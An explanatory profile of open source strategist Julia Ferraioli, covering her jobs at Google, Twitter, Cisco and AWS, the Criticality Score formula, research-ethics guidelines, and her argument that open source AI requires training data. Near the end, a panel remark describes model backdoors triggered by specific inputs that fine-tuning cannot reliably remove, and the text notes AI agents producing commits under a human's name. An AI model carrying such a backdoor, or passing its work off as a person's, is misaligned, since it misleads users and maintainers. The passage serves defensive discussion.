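# Julia Ferraioli: career in open source at Google and AWS, research, and views on open source AI

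## What jobs has Julia Ferraioli held in open source?

Julia Ferraioli is an open source strategist and researcher in the United States who has worked at Google, Twitter, Cisco and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Ferraioli argues that an AI system is not open source unless its developers also share its training data, and left the Open Source Initiative, whose definition does not require that. Ferraioli's career is relevant to this dispute because it spans both AI and open source. Ferraioli did machine learning research before working on open source, taught programmers to use Google's machine learning software, and then spent years working on the practical side of open source at large companies.

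Ferraioli has worked in both open source program management and developer relations. Open source software is software whose owners make the source code available and let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets out what a license must allow, and approves licenses that meet it. Many technology companies have an open source programs office (OSPO), a team that manages how the company uses, releases and supports open source software. Developer relations staff, often called "developer advocates", help outside programmers use a company's technology through talks, tutorials and sample code.

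Most public information about these jobs comes from biographies on conference websites. Speakers usually write these themselves and don't always update them, so a title in a conference program is decent evidence that Ferraioli held a job around that date, but it doesn't reliably show when the job began.

### Education and developer relations

Ferraioli has a bachelor's degree from Bryn Mawr College and a master's in computer science from the University of Rochester, according to a biography at ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering. Ferraioli's profile on the programmers' site DEV Community lists the same two institutions, and neither profile gives graduation years. Ferraioli's early research was in machine learning, robotics, human-computer interaction and accessibility (making technology usable by disabled people), according to MSR (2025), a conference on mining software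 repositories. Ferraioli writes on the speaker directory Sessionize that a love of open source began during that machine learning research.

At Google, Ferraioli worked as a developer advocate for Google Cloud Platform. In that role, she gave a 2014 talk on Docker and Kubernetes at DevOpsDays, a conference series for people who build and run software systems. Docker packages a program with everything it needs in a "container" that runs the same way on any machine. Kubernetes, which originated at Google, starts and manages containers across many machines.

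*Blocks in containers* (Ferraioli, 2016), a slide deck from May 2016, shows how such talks worked, using the video game Minecraft as its example. Ferraioli wanted an application that many people already understood, that existed before containers became popular, and that was complex enough to make the exercise worthwhile. The first attempt installs Java, downloads the game's server program and starts it in the background, but nothing happens. Ferraioli then runs the container in the foreground to see the log and finds that the server has quit because nobody accepted the license agreement. The fix is a short script that checks for acceptance before starting the server. The talk then moves on to Kubernetes, with one command to run the repaired container and another to open it to players. The audience learns the tools by watching a plausible mistake get fixed, which is more useful than watching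 a demonstration without errors.

The same year, Ferraioli taught a tutorial called "Diving into Machine Learning through TensorFlow" at PyCon, the main US conference for the Python programming language. TensorFlow is a machine learning library that Google had released as open source a few months earlier. PyCon (2016) described her as a Senior Developer Advocate with Google Cloud Platform.

### Google's open source programs office

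That title seems to conflict with Ferraioli's profile on the professional networking site Polywork. There, Ferraioli dated a job as Technical Program Manager at Google Open Source from April 2015 to May 2021, a period that includes PyCon 2016. PyCon may have printed an out-of-date biography, but the Minecraft and TensorFlow sessions were developer relations work, which fits the title. More likely, the Polywork entry merges two successive Google jobs under the later title. If so, Ferraioli moved to the open source office some time after the spring of 2016, though neither profile shows when. Ferraioli was certainly there by December 2020, and FOSS Backstage (2021), a conference on running open source projects, listed Ferraioli as a Technical Program Manager in the office.

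Google started its OSPO in 2004 and describes it as one of the first in the industry. The office was originally meant to help Google build on open source software and release its own technology under open licenses. In 2005 it launched Google Summer of Code, a mentoring program, and it later added programs for documentation, security and the enforcement of codes of conduct. Little detail is available about Ferraioli's part in this work. LeadDev's undated author page, *Julia Ferraioli*, lists compliance, sustainability, tooling and research as her areas of work as a technical program manager. Compliance here means following the license terms on other people's code, and sustainability concerns whether a project will still have maintainers in a few years.

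### The Criticality Score

On 10 December 2020, Google (2020) announced the Criticality Score, an automated rating of how important an open source project is. Ferraioli signed the announcement with Abhishek Arya, Kim Lewandowski and Dan Lorenc.

The four described open source as suffering from a "tragedy of the commons". Nearly every organization builds products on it, while many projects lack time, money and attention. The standard example is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Pfeiffer recounts in *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* that in 2014, two-thirds of web servers ran OpenSSL, and the project had a few volunteers and one full-time developer on a low income. Most people learned of this only when a serious flaw called Heartbleed came to light. Google wanted to find such projects beforehand, so that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF),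 an industry body, could direct money and help to them.

To do that at scale, someone has to turn "critical" into a number. The announcement defined criticality as "the influence and importance of a project" and conceded that a dependency vital to one company may be irrelevant to another. The score runs from 0 to 1. The project's documentation, Securing Critical Projects WG's *Criticality Score*, credits the formula to Rob Pike, one of the designers of the programming language Go:

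$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i} \sum_i \alpha_i \, \frac{\log(1+S_i)}{\log(1+\max(S_i, T_i))}$$

Each *S* is a signal that a program can count, such as the number of contributors. Each *α* is the weight of that signal, and each *T* is a threshold above which a higher count adds nothing. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 matters about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

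The table applies the formula to Kubernetes, using the counts in an early release of the Securing Critical Projects WG's tool, *Open Source Project Criticality Score*. The last column shows each weighted signal divided by 8.5, the sum of the weights.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 79 | 0.107 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
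| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,664 | 0.227 |
| Organizations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.088 |
| Commits (saved changes) per week | 1 | 1,000 | 102.7 | 0.079 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 76 | 0.059 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,906 | 0.055 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,136 | 0.059 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.7 | 0.081 |
| Mentions in other projects' commits | 2 | 500,000 | 407,254 | 0.232 |

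Kubernetes had 3,664 contributors against a threshold of 5,000, and log(3,665) divided by log(5,001) is 0.9635. Multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 1.927, and dividing that by 8.5 gives 0.227. The other rows work the same way, and the total is 0.9862, which matches the score in the tool's documentation. Because of the logarithm, a project with only 10 contributors would still get 28% of the available credit for contributors.

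The negative weight on "months since last update" lowers the scores of abandoned projects, by 0.118 after ten years without an update. A freshly updated project that reached every other threshold would score 9.5 divided by 8.5, or about 1.12, so the formula alone does not keep scores between 0 and 1. A worked example in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* leaves the −1 out of the total weight, using 9.5 instead of 8.5, so the sample project gets 0.841 when it should get 0.941.

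In the original paper, Pike suggested downloads and dependents (packages that rely on the one being scored) as possible signals, but Pfeiffer found no weights or thresholds in it and no explanation from the project of how it chose them. The default settings file is nonetheless named after Pike. OpenSSF (2023) used one called "original_pike" in a demonstration that scored the dependencies of several of its own projects. Ferraioli helped launch the Criticality Score and Pike devised the mathematics, but the announcement does not list what each of its four signatories did.

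Pfeiffer, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, doubted that the Criticality Score could find the next OpenSSL and tested it using two other measures. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, ranks a package highly when other highly ranked packages depend on it. The "truck factor" is the number of developers a project could lose before it is in trouble. Pfeiffer computed PageRank for packages in 15 ecosystems, then calculated truck factors and Criticality Scores for the projects behind the top packages in five of them.

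Indirect dependencies mattered a great deal. Only 0.5% of packages in Maven, a repository for Java, depended directly on a testing library called hamcrest-core, but 34% depended on it within three steps. The Criticality Score barely reflected such dependencies, and its correlation with PageRank across 92 projects was 0.03. Its correlation with the truck factor was 0.54, so projects with more core developers tended to score as more critical. A collection of TypeScript type definitions, with knowledge of its code spread over 22 developers, scored 0.93. The Python package idna, one of the most central in its ecosystem and mainly the work of one person, scored 0.48.

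The disagreement is partly about what "criticality" means. Google defined it as influence and importance, and a large, busy project can have plenty of both. Pfeiffer wanted to find projects that are important *and* short of people. But Google's announcement also said it wanted to direct help to projects that lack it, and a formula that adds points for each extra contributor partly works against that goal. Pfeiffer's alternative also has problems. His truck factor gives extra weight to whoever wrote the original code, so the Python library requests appears to depend on one person even though a group now maintains it. His data also doesn't extend across ecosystems, so it could not have flagged OpenSSL either.

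Nesbitt (2026) argued more generally, in *The Mismeasure of Open Source*, that attempts to score projects keep relying on whatever signals are easy to download, mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub. Nesbitt did not single out any one model, but several of the points apply to the Criticality Score. Its published lists cover only projects on GitHub, as its maintainers acknowledge, while a lot of old and essential software is hosted elsewhere. A low rate of commits can mean that a program is finished. And AI coding agents can now produce a steady stream of maintenance commits under a human's name, so activity no longer proves that a person is maintaining the project.

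Some of these errors affect the score more than others. Nesbitt notes that curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, credits over 3,600 contributors, but GitHub's interface returns only a few hundred of them. Using 300 instead of 3,600 lowers the score by only about 0.07, because the formula uses a logarithm. The problem is worse when a project looks small on every signal at once, which Nesbitt thinks is typical of old system libraries.

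Despite these criticisms, the Linux Foundation still uses the score, along with some manual curation, to decide which outside projects to include in its public index. It plans to extend coverage to the 10,000 highest-scoring projects.

### Twitter, Cisco and Open Chapters

According to the dates on Polywork, Ferraioli left Google in May 2021 and worked at Twitter as a Senior Technical Program Manager from June 2021 to April 2022. Ferraioli's profile doesn't describe the work there. In July 2021, Ferraioli also co-founded Open Source Stories, a community project that records the experiences of people in open source.

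Ferraioli next worked at Cisco, the networking equipment company, although the evidence is thinner. The Polywork profile lists another job starting in May 2022 but gives no title or employer. In June 2023, *Upstream speaker spotlight* (Bixby, 2023) named Google, Twitter and Cisco as companies where Ferraioli had managed open source projects. The blank entry is therefore probably Cisco. Even if it isn't, the Cisco job seems to fall between spring 2022 and mid-2023. Cisco supports the OSI and has an OSPO, which, according to Cisco's *Compliance*, oversees the company's open source contributions and license compliance. Neither the Polywork profile nor the spotlight gives Ferraioli's title at Cisco or makes clear whether Ferraioli worked in the OSPO.

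In 2023 Ferraioli was working independently. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that held a symposium that year, listed her as an "independent open source strategist" and as "Researcher and Practitioner at Open Chapters". SeaGL, a free software conference in Seattle, gave the same affiliation for its 2023 event.

Open Chapters was a consultancy whose website offered organizations help with open source strategy, policies, license compliance and leadership training. It also sold research, including help choosing the right metrics for open source systems. Ferraioli, who had helped launch the Criticality Score, was an obvious fit for that service. An undated copy of the site lists only the community organizer Robin Riley on the team page and doesn't mention Ferraioli. The copy may be from before or after Ferraioli's time there, and it doesn't show whether Ferraioli was a founder, a partner or an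 associate.

### Amazon Web Services

By February 2024 Ferraioli had returned to a large company. On 3 February, FOSDEM (2024), an annual open source conference in Brussels, introduced Ferraioli as the AI/ML (machine learning) Open Source Strategist at AWS. Together with the SeaGL listing, this places the move between late 2023 and the start of February 2024. The earlier date is uncertain, since a speaker may send in a biography months before the event.

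It is unclear what an AI/ML open source strategist does, and none of the conferences that printed the title explained it. The fullest description is on Sessionize, where Ferraioli's work ranges "from helping develop strategy for projects to securing infrastructure", with the aim of keeping open source sustainable. But that description covers Ferraioli's contributions to open source in general and would also fit the years at Google. It leaves out which AWS products or projects the job involves and whether Ferraioli has any say in what AWS releases as open source.

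Ferraioli's research is separate from the AWS job, and it would be a mistake to read it as an AWS position. FOSDEM's 2024 biography mentioned Ferraioli's "current research", and FOSDEM (2025) called it "current independent research" when Ferraioli sat on a panel there about when an AI system counts as free or open. At MSR in April 2025, Ferraioli's registered affiliation was "Self", and AWS appeared only in the biography. It also seems sensible not to read Ferraioli's public statements on AI as AWS positions, because AWS has a commercial interest in how people define open source AI and Ferraioli's biographies do not present the views as the company's.

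Ferraioli appeared with the AWS title again in a session on open source and AI at a 2024 conference of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, according to its *Speaker* page. The latest dated listing with that title is MSR's, from April 2025. Sessionize also lists the title, on an undated page that warns that the site does not vouch for speakers' descriptions of themselves. Neither listing establishes that Ferraioli still held the job in late 2026.

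## What has Ferraioli's research and community work argued?

Ferraioli's main research publication is *Beyond the Repository* (Casari, Ferraioli and Lovato, 2023), a set of guidelines for people who study open source. It appeared in May 2023 in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for working software engineers, and in October in *Communications of the ACM*, which reaches more academics.

Amanda Casari is a researcher and engineer in Google's open source programs office, where Ferraioli used to work. Juniper Lovato studies data ethics and complex systems at the University of Vermont. All three discussed the article in November 2023 on the Sustain podcast episode *Amanda Casari, Julie Ferraioli & Juniper Lovato and open source ecosystems research*. Ferraioli, by then a partner at Open Chapters, said that emotionally difficult experiences had inspired the guidelines.

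### Repositories and ecosystems

A repository is where a project keeps its code and the history of changes to it, sometimes along with bug reports and discussion. An open source ecosystem is a collection of repositories together with the people, norms and incentives around them. Much of the existing research covers only repositories, and Casari and colleagues think it misses a lot as a result. According to Open Source Stories, Casari's own contributions to open source include filing issues and testing fixes, as well as moving chairs and baking pies, which a commit log doesn't record.

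Careless research can also do damage. It makes more work for overworked volunteers and can strain expensive infrastructure that wasn't built for research. The abstract of *Beyond the repo* (Ferraioli and Lovato, 2023) on Google's research site also mentions emotional stress. Some researchers treat critical software as a test bed without asking the community or helping to fix the problems they find.

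The usual example is the University of Minnesota, where researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as part of a study of its security practices. Many people spent a lot of time evaluating those patches, and the kernel's developers banned the entire university in response. Ferraioli and Casari (2024) quoted one commentator on the affair, who said "Nobody hired this group," when they presented *Beyond the Repository* at FOSDEM.

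### The nine practices

The article recommends nine practices, in this order:

1. Treat open source ecosystems as systems "in production", meaning that people already rely on them. Open source code may run an insulin pump, model water quality or decide who qualifies for benefits. Many of the people affected don't know they depend on it, so nobody can ask for their consent to an experiment.
2. Assume that money and free time are unevenly distributed. Caring for a family, a disability, a bad internet connection or sanctions on a country can all keep people from contributing, and the data won't show why. Employers also look at open source activity when hiring, which rewards countable work over design or accessibility testing.
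3. Follow the license on everything, and otherwise assume that the creator keeps all rights. A project's code license may not cover its chat logs or photographs. Wikimedia Commons, for example, considers the rights of the person in a picture as well as those of the photographer.
4. Be specific about which part of open source the data describe and how the researcher sampled it. A convenient old dataset may not represent another community or another decade.
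5. Work within each community's customs and improve its existing programs, even if the results aren't novel enough to impress other scientists. Someone who finds a security flaw should report it through the project's own process before publishing.
6. Ask people about themselves instead of inferring it. Open source has no baseline population data against which to check an algorithm's guesses, and one person may keep paid and private contributions apart for good reason.
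7. Keep the social side in the research question. Who made the software, and under what circumstances, helps explain its quality.
8. Consult the community from the design stage onward, and get informed consent when collecting new data about people. The authors want this even where a platform's terms of service permit scraping.
9. Balance transparency against privacy. Two harmless datasets can expose someone when a researcher combines them, so raw data sometimes has to stay private.

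For the last point, the authors recommend using two existing sets of principles together. Under FAIR, others should be able to find, access, combine and reuse the data. CARE, which comes from Indigenous data governance, concerns who benefits from the data and who has authority over it.

The advice to get consent and the claim that consent is impossible concern different people. A researcher can ask a project's contributors whether they want to take part in a study, but can't ask a patient whose insulin pump contains the project's code. So an interview study can go ahead with consent, while an experiment that alters the software needs extreme caution even if every maintainer agrees.

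Casari and colleagues' warning about valuing work according to convenient data also applies to the Criticality Score, which Ferraioli had helped launch. The score wasn't a study of people, but it doesn't directly count design or accessibility testing.

### How a study would change

A researcher could quickly look for scientific software projects that are about to lose their maintainers by downloading the commit logs, merging email addresses that seem to belong to the same person, and flagging any project with few active authors. This could cover thousands of projects without the researcher talking to anyone.

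Under the guidelines, the researcher would first narrow the claim from "open source" to, say, scientific Python libraries on GitHub, then ask maintainers whether the question is useful and whether they agree to take part. A survey would cover what the log leaves out: who gets paid, who does the unrecorded work, and whether the project wants more contributors. A project might have little logged activity because its only maintainer has just had a child, for example. The researcher would let people identify their own accounts instead of guessing which accounts belong to the same person, show the findings to the projects, and publish totals instead of names.

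A real study worked much like this, though it began before the article came out. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023) combined GitHub data with surveys of project leaders at the start, after six months and after a year. The surveys gave the numbers some context, since a tool for 200 geophysicists doesn't need as much activity as pandas, a popular data analysis library. When GitHub reported that a project had no license, the researchers checked by hand, because GitHub sometimes missed licenses in unusual places.

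They got consent from each project's leader, asked for a public notice in the repository, and reported GitHub data only for whole projects. If a repository had no notice, they submitted one themselves and excluded that change from their activity counts. They posted most of the survey answers online under pseudonyms, along with the analysis code, but kept the GitHub data private.

These steps had drawbacks. Of 140 people who answered the first survey, 115 passed the screening question, but only 38 completed it and became participants. Those 38 probably aren't typical, since a maintainer about to quit has little reason to fill in a questionnaire. Some maintainers strongly opposed the notice, and one respondent called the researchers "a bit overcautious". Asking for consent also takes up the time of the people the guidelines are meant to protect. The largest project had more than 1,200 contributors,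 so getting a leader's consent was a workable compromise, but well short of asking everyone. Casari and colleagues don't say how to make these trade-offs.

### Evidence and reception

*Beyond the Repository* uses cases to argue for its guidance. It does not test whether studies that follow the guidance do less harm or reach better conclusions, and the Sustain episode's notes describe it as more editorial than research. Some of the advice rests on points that don't need an experiment, such as that volunteers dislike having their time wasted. But the claim that repositories alone give misleading answers is factual and needs data.

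At FOSDEM, Ferraioli and Casari gave the example of a long-running study in industry that found no general model for predicting developers' well-being from software repositories. One negative result doesn't rule out every such model, but it is evidence against inferring a person's state of mind from a commit log. They also cited a 2016 complaint from a GitHub user who didn't mind people browsing a profile and getting in touch, but objected to researchers emailing tens of thousands of people because one dataset made it easy.

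The clearest criticism came up on Sustain, where host Richard Littauer raised the Linux case and said that ethical concerns go beyond production systems. One speaker warned that treating "production as the end line for ethical values" would hurt communities whose software isn't ready for production. This is a fair objection to the article's opening argument, because the risk to insulin pumps is a reason not to tamper with widely used code but doesn't show what is wrong with tricking the two maintainers of a hobby project. The later advice on consent covers that case better because it rests on what researchers owe the people they study, regardless of how many users the software has.

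There is little evidence of how far researchers have taken up the guidelines. They were needed, though. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) cites a review of more than 100 papers from 2006 to 2021, which found that only a few discussed ethics or anonymization. Those papers all came out before the article, so the review doesn't measure its effect. The same work cites research by Feitelson that found open source developers largely willing to be studied if researchers are transparent. The guidelines therefore seem less of an obstacle to research, at least for studies that don't depend on deception.

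### Open Source Stories

Casari and Ferraioli had already started collecting some of what repositories leave out. While planning a research project called OCEAN (Open source Complex Ecosystems And Networks), they ran out of whiteboard space and began interviewing people about decisions and contributions that no dataset recorded. They wished everyone could hear the answers, and co-founded Open Source Stories in 2021 to record them. The website's premise, worded much like the later article's title, is that "Open source is more than what we find in a repository."

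Participants record a conversation in person or remotely through StoryCorps, an oral history service. If they publish it, StoryCorps also archives it at the US Library of Congress. In its guide *Contribute a story*, the project gives priority to people whose work doesn't show up on a dashboard, communities that have been through major changes, and decision makers willing to explain them.

The project's feed lists 29 stories from October 2021 to June 2025, not counting translations. Joe Beda talks about open source since making the first commit to Kubernetes, Jessica Tegner describes becoming a maintainer by asking to be one, and Nicolas Steenhout discusses barriers that disabled people face. Littauer also recorded a story, more than a year before hosting the authors on Sustain.

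The project published ten stories in 2023, its most in any year, but only two in the first half of 2025. That July it launched a month-long drive for new contributors. The interviews can show how a decision came about or what a job involves, but not how common an experience is, because the participants are volunteers and several are already prominent. Ferraioli has also given a talk on past open source failures, another part of the history that code alone doesn't preserve.

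### A social model of open source

In six articles for the engineering site LeadDev, Ferraioli turned from researchers to the people who run projects. The first, *A vision for a social model of open source* (2021), distinguishes a "technical model", which is what the license lets people do with the code, from a "social model", which covers what they can expect from the project and the people behind it.

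Ferraioli would not change the definition of open source to require that a project accept contributions or have active maintainers, as some people do. Ferraioli would describe those things separately, starting with why the project is open. Python and Kubernetes exist for collaboration, while other projects demonstrate a technology, teach, let readers check published research, help people use another product, or give someone a place to experiment. A user who expects regular updates from code released with a research paper will be disappointed, even though nobody has broken a promise to provide them. Ferraioli made the same point about research code in a 2022 interview, The New Stack's *The Social Model of Open Source*. The interview also includes a detail missing from the career record, that Ferraioli's job at Cisco was open source technical leader in its open source programs office.

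*Why open source projects should embrace operational transparency* (2022) argues that projects should publish how they make decisions, which organizations they have ties to, who funds them and who is on the core team. Adopting software is a commitment because replacing it later can be expensive. Published finances give a company some warning before a project runs out of money, and a list of maintainers shows when too few are left. Corporate backing can make a project's future harder to predict, but it can also pay for security and usability work, so Ferraioli wants projects to disclose it and let users decide. The article's examples include Node.js, which explains how it seeks consensus, and Homebrew, which is open about its donations.

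Most of this information already exists somewhere, but finding it by hand for every component of a large program is impractical. In *Bringing together a social model of open source*, Ferraioli (2022) used the example of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal, which had 223 direct open source dependencies, each with dependencies of its own. Ferraioli therefore proposed that projects publish the details in a standard place and in a format that software can read. Tools could then warn of maintainer burnout or help a project move to a new host.

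The system's weakness is that exhausted maintainers are the least likely to update a file about their exhaustion, so the warning may fail where it matters most. Ferraioli said the system must take maintainers little or no effort, and admitted that it would need wide agreement to work. It would fit the research guidelines, since projects would describe themselves instead of leaving outsiders to guess. According to Ferraioli, GitHub did adopt a smaller suggestion, to display codes of conduct alongside a project's introduction and license.

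### Code that disabled developers can use

Kennedy (2018), in *GopherCon 2018*, reported that Ferraioli spoke at a conference for users of the Go programming language about how published code can still be hard to read for someone who relies on a screen reader, which turns text into speech. Ferraioli was on Google's open source team by 2018, according to Kennedy. A later article, *Writing accessible code* (2020), draws on Ferraioli's experience as a disabled engineer whose favorite editor didn't work with screen readers.

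The article improves three lines of Go that define three vectors, swap two of them and add them all up, without changing what the program does. Ferraioli first moves the third vector's definition down to just before the program needs it, so that the reader has less to remember. Ferraioli then chooses names that a screen reader can pronounce, changing `swapTwoVecs` to `swap` and the cryptic `t` to `total`. The vectors become `a`, `b` and `c`, since a single letter can signal that a variable is short-lived. Finally, a blank line separates the two steps so that the listener knows where to pause.

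Ferraioli presents these as lessons from practice and did not test them with disabled programmers. Short names may also work better in a three-line example than in a large program. But the changes take little effort, and most help sighted readers too.

### Openness beyond the license

In an undated essay, *Open source and social systems*, Ferraioli explains why licenses get so much attention. A US commission's report in 1978 and a court ruling in 1984 established that copyright covers software. Programmers who wanted to keep sharing code responded by creating open licenses. Licenses deal with the finished code, and Ferraioli argues that people have defined open source by its output ever since and neglected the relationships that produce it.

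The LeadDev articles, Open Source Stories and *Beyond the Repository* share the idea that openness involves more than a license and published code. None of them treats the license as optional, and the social model keeps the Open Source Definition as its minimum. They also don't ask for everything to be public. Ferraioli wants projects to reveal who makes the decisions and who pays, but *Beyond the Repository* defends a contributor's right to keep two online identities separate.

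## What does Ferraioli say an AI system must share to be open source?

Ferraioli thinks developers must share everything someone else would need to rebuild the system, including the training data. A machine learning model learns patterns from that data and stores them as numbers called weights, which determine its output. Companies often publish a model's weights but not its training data, and still call the model open source. The OSI's definition of open source AI requires more than publishing the weights, but Ferraioli thinks it should be stricter.

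### From Weka to a test for open machine learning

Ferraioli first came across open source by using Weka, a library of machine learning algorithms. In a FOSDEM talk on 4 February 2024, *A Principled Component Analysis of Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, Ferraioli recalled using it for research on clustering, in which an algorithm sorts data into groups using feedback from users. Anyone could read Weka's code, and researchers at the University of Texas had already modified it and shared their version. Ferraioli could build on algorithms that better mathematicians had checked.

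Ferraioli gave the talk after joining AWS. Its title is a pun on principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many variables to a few. Ferraioli similarly sorted the parts of a machine learning system into data, code, output and "other stuff", and asked which of them someone would need to "recompile" a model, meaning to build it again from scratch.

The "other stuff" includes hardware and training time. Ferraioli once took a one-day course in which students competed to train the most accurate model, and one got a nearly perfect score by training a model for two days. Code is easier because the rules for open source software already cover it. For data, Ferraioli said developers must share the entire dataset and explain how they collected it. Sharing only the finished model isn't enough, because a person can look at a matrix of numbers and still not understand it.

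Ferraioli also raised problems with this answer. Large datasets cost a lot to host, and some contain personal information that could put people at risk. Ferraioli suggested that some systems may not be suitable for open source.

At State of Open Con in London, also in early 2024, Ferraioli reduced this to four things a user needs access to, AI Business' *Amazon ML Expert* reported: the model, the underlying data, the code and the metadata (information about the data and how the developers used it). With all four, Ferraioli said, "I can verify it. I can reproduce it. I can change it." The user can also "vehemently disagree with it". For example, if the developers filtered out text in a dialect they considered low quality, someone who objects can find that decision and train a version without the filter. Meta's Llama 2 doesn't meet these requirements because Meta published the weights but not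 the training data.

Ferraioli gave another reason a year later, on the FOSDEM panel *When is an AI system free/open* (2025). She said people who adopt a model should be able to give "informed consent" to its risks. This applies even to people who will never train a model, since someone else can inspect the data and warn them.

### What the OSAID requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. Under the definition, people must be free to use an open source AI system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, developers must provide the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The code must include a full specification of how they processed and filtered the data, according to BigDATAwire (2024).

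They must also provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It consists of a description of all the training data, a list of the publicly available data and where to get it, and a list of data that other parties supply, possibly for a fee. Developers only have to describe the data they can't share.

Even people who work closely with the definition describe its data requirement differently. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who run open source offices, list "the actual dataset, when allowed" among the requirements. The Open Source Initiative wrote in its release candidate announcement, *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, that the new wording "clarifies that all the training data needs to be shared and disclosed". But the definition requires a list of sources and does not oblige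 developers to supply a copy of the data, even when the law would let them.

Data information is still a real requirement. The OSPO Alliance notes that Llama, Mixtral and Granite, well-known models with public weights, don't comply with the OSAID. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation for Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. The documentation attributes the data to the open internet, public repositories and third parties, which isn't enough information for anyone to rebuild the model.

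### Testing the claim on Whisper

Ferraioli set out the objection to the OSAID in a 2024 blog post, *On open source AI*. The Linux news site LWN summarized it that October, and a reader quotes the summary in LWN's *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024). Ferraioli argued that without the data, the OSAID guarantees only the ability to use and distribute a system. People could also build on it through fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), but Ferraioli did not count this as full modification.

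In May 2024, someone on the OSI's forum suggested that the published data description for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, might be good enough. Ferraioli replied in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that Whisper would "almost" qualify if the description was complete, but wanted the dates on which OpenAI had retrieved the data. This position was softer than asking for the whole dataset, and it seems to rest on a misunderstanding, because the description covers the recordings OpenAI used to evaluate Whisper, not the ones it used for training.

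OpenAI described Whisper's training data only as 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. It released the weights and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. To meet the OSAID, OpenAI would have to add the training code and a proper account of its data sources, but it could still withhold the recordings.

The recipient could use Whisper for anything, from subtitling films to transcribing court hearings, without asking OpenAI. They could also share copies, with or without changes. The missing data doesn't restrict either freedom.

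Studying Whisper would be harder. The recipient could read the code, measure error rates for different accents and examine how the weights respond to a recording. They could find out when Whisper writes down words that nobody spoke, but they couldn't search the training transcripts to see where those words came from. They also couldn't check whether OpenAI had accidentally trained Whisper on recordings from a standard test, which would inflate its score. This does happen with language models. In the same forum thread, the linguist Mark Dingemanse cited a project that found questions from several well-known tests in large open datasets.

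The recipient could modify Whisper by fine-tuning it on recordings of doctors, for example, which would probably make it better at medical terms. This counts as modification under the OSAID because it changes the system's output. But the recipient couldn't remove a batch of bad transcripts from the original data and train again on the rest. They could try to collect the recordings again from OpenAI's list, though some would have changed or disappeared. Ferraioli raised this problem on the forum with a hypothetical model trained on Wikipedia, where even a list of articles isn't enough without the date of each copy. Ferraioli also asked whether a system is really open if everyone has to pay for Reddit's data to modify it, which the final OSAID allows.

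On the 2025 panel, a speaker who works in security argued that fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. To remove one reliably, the developers have to clean the data and retrain from an earlier point. Someone without the data has a harder time finding the cause and can't make this fix.

Ferraioli's claim therefore holds for use and sharing, but it is too strong for study and modification. A recipient can learn a lot about Whisper by testing it and can modify it usefully by fine-tuning, but they can't trace a behavior to its source in the training data and change it there.

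### Is training data the source code of a model?

The OSI's main reply is that people don't need the training data to modify a model. This argument relies on the definition of source code in the GNU General Public License, a widely used open source license, as the preferred form of a program for making modifications. For ordinary software, that form is the text a programmer edits. A compiler turns the text into a binary, a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read.

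Ferraioli compared a trained model to a binary. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 20 May 2024 summarized the argument as being that nobody calls a binary open source if its source code isn't available. Valentino Giudice, another forum participant, thought the comparison was misleading. Source code and a binary are two versions of the same program, but different datasets drawn from similar material can produce nearly the same model. The data also doesn't explain step by step what the model does. These differences are real, but they don't settle whether someone needs the data to make a particular change to the model.

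Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied to Ferraioli that people should ask which components someone needs to change an AI system's output, instead of looking for its "source". He later added that nobody was retraining OLMo or Pythia, two unusually open language models, to check the result, the way the Debian project rebuilds software packages. Retraining costs a lot and doesn't produce an identical model, so people fine-tune instead. An LWN reader similarly said that starting from the weights saves a huge amount of computing.

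Ferraioli "vehemently" disagreed, arguing that a rebuilt model should give statistically similar results even if its weights aren't identical, and that people may need to retrain models in the future even if few do now. Maffulli himself accepted that developers might retrain a model to fix a security problem if working around it cost more.

The preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change someone wants to make. A developer would use the weights to teach a model medical terms, but would need the training data to remove unreliable material. The company that trained the model can do both, while a recipient without the data can only do the first. Open source normally lets recipients make the same changes as the original developer, and this is the best argument for Ferraioli's position.

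Few people can afford to retrain a large model, which weakens the argument in practice. But many machine learning systems are small, and training may get cheaper. Another LWN reader pointed out that someone who invents a much cheaper training method needs the original data to show that it works equally well. On the FOSDEM panel, a speaker, apparently Ferraioli, recalled that most people once couldn't recompile their operating system kernel either, and that advocates pushed for the source code anyway.

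### Data that developers can't lawfully share

Maffulli also argued that copyright and privacy laws often prevent developers from distributing training data, and that the rules vary by country. His example was the Pile, a text collection used to train Pythia. It might be legal to distribute in Japan but not in the United States, and its host had taken it down after a copyright complaint. If open source status depends on the data, a model could lose that status because of a dispute its developers can't control.

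Ferraioli replied that the OSI was defining what open source AI means "in spirit", not writing a law, and that a definition built around current law would be brittle. This doesn't help developers who can't legally release their data, but *Overarching concerns with Draft v.0.0.8 and suggested modifications* (Ferraioli and Callaway, 2024) had already suggested that they could substitute synthetic data, meaning artificial data that gives comparable results in training. For example, a hospital might publish artificial scans in place of its patients' scans.

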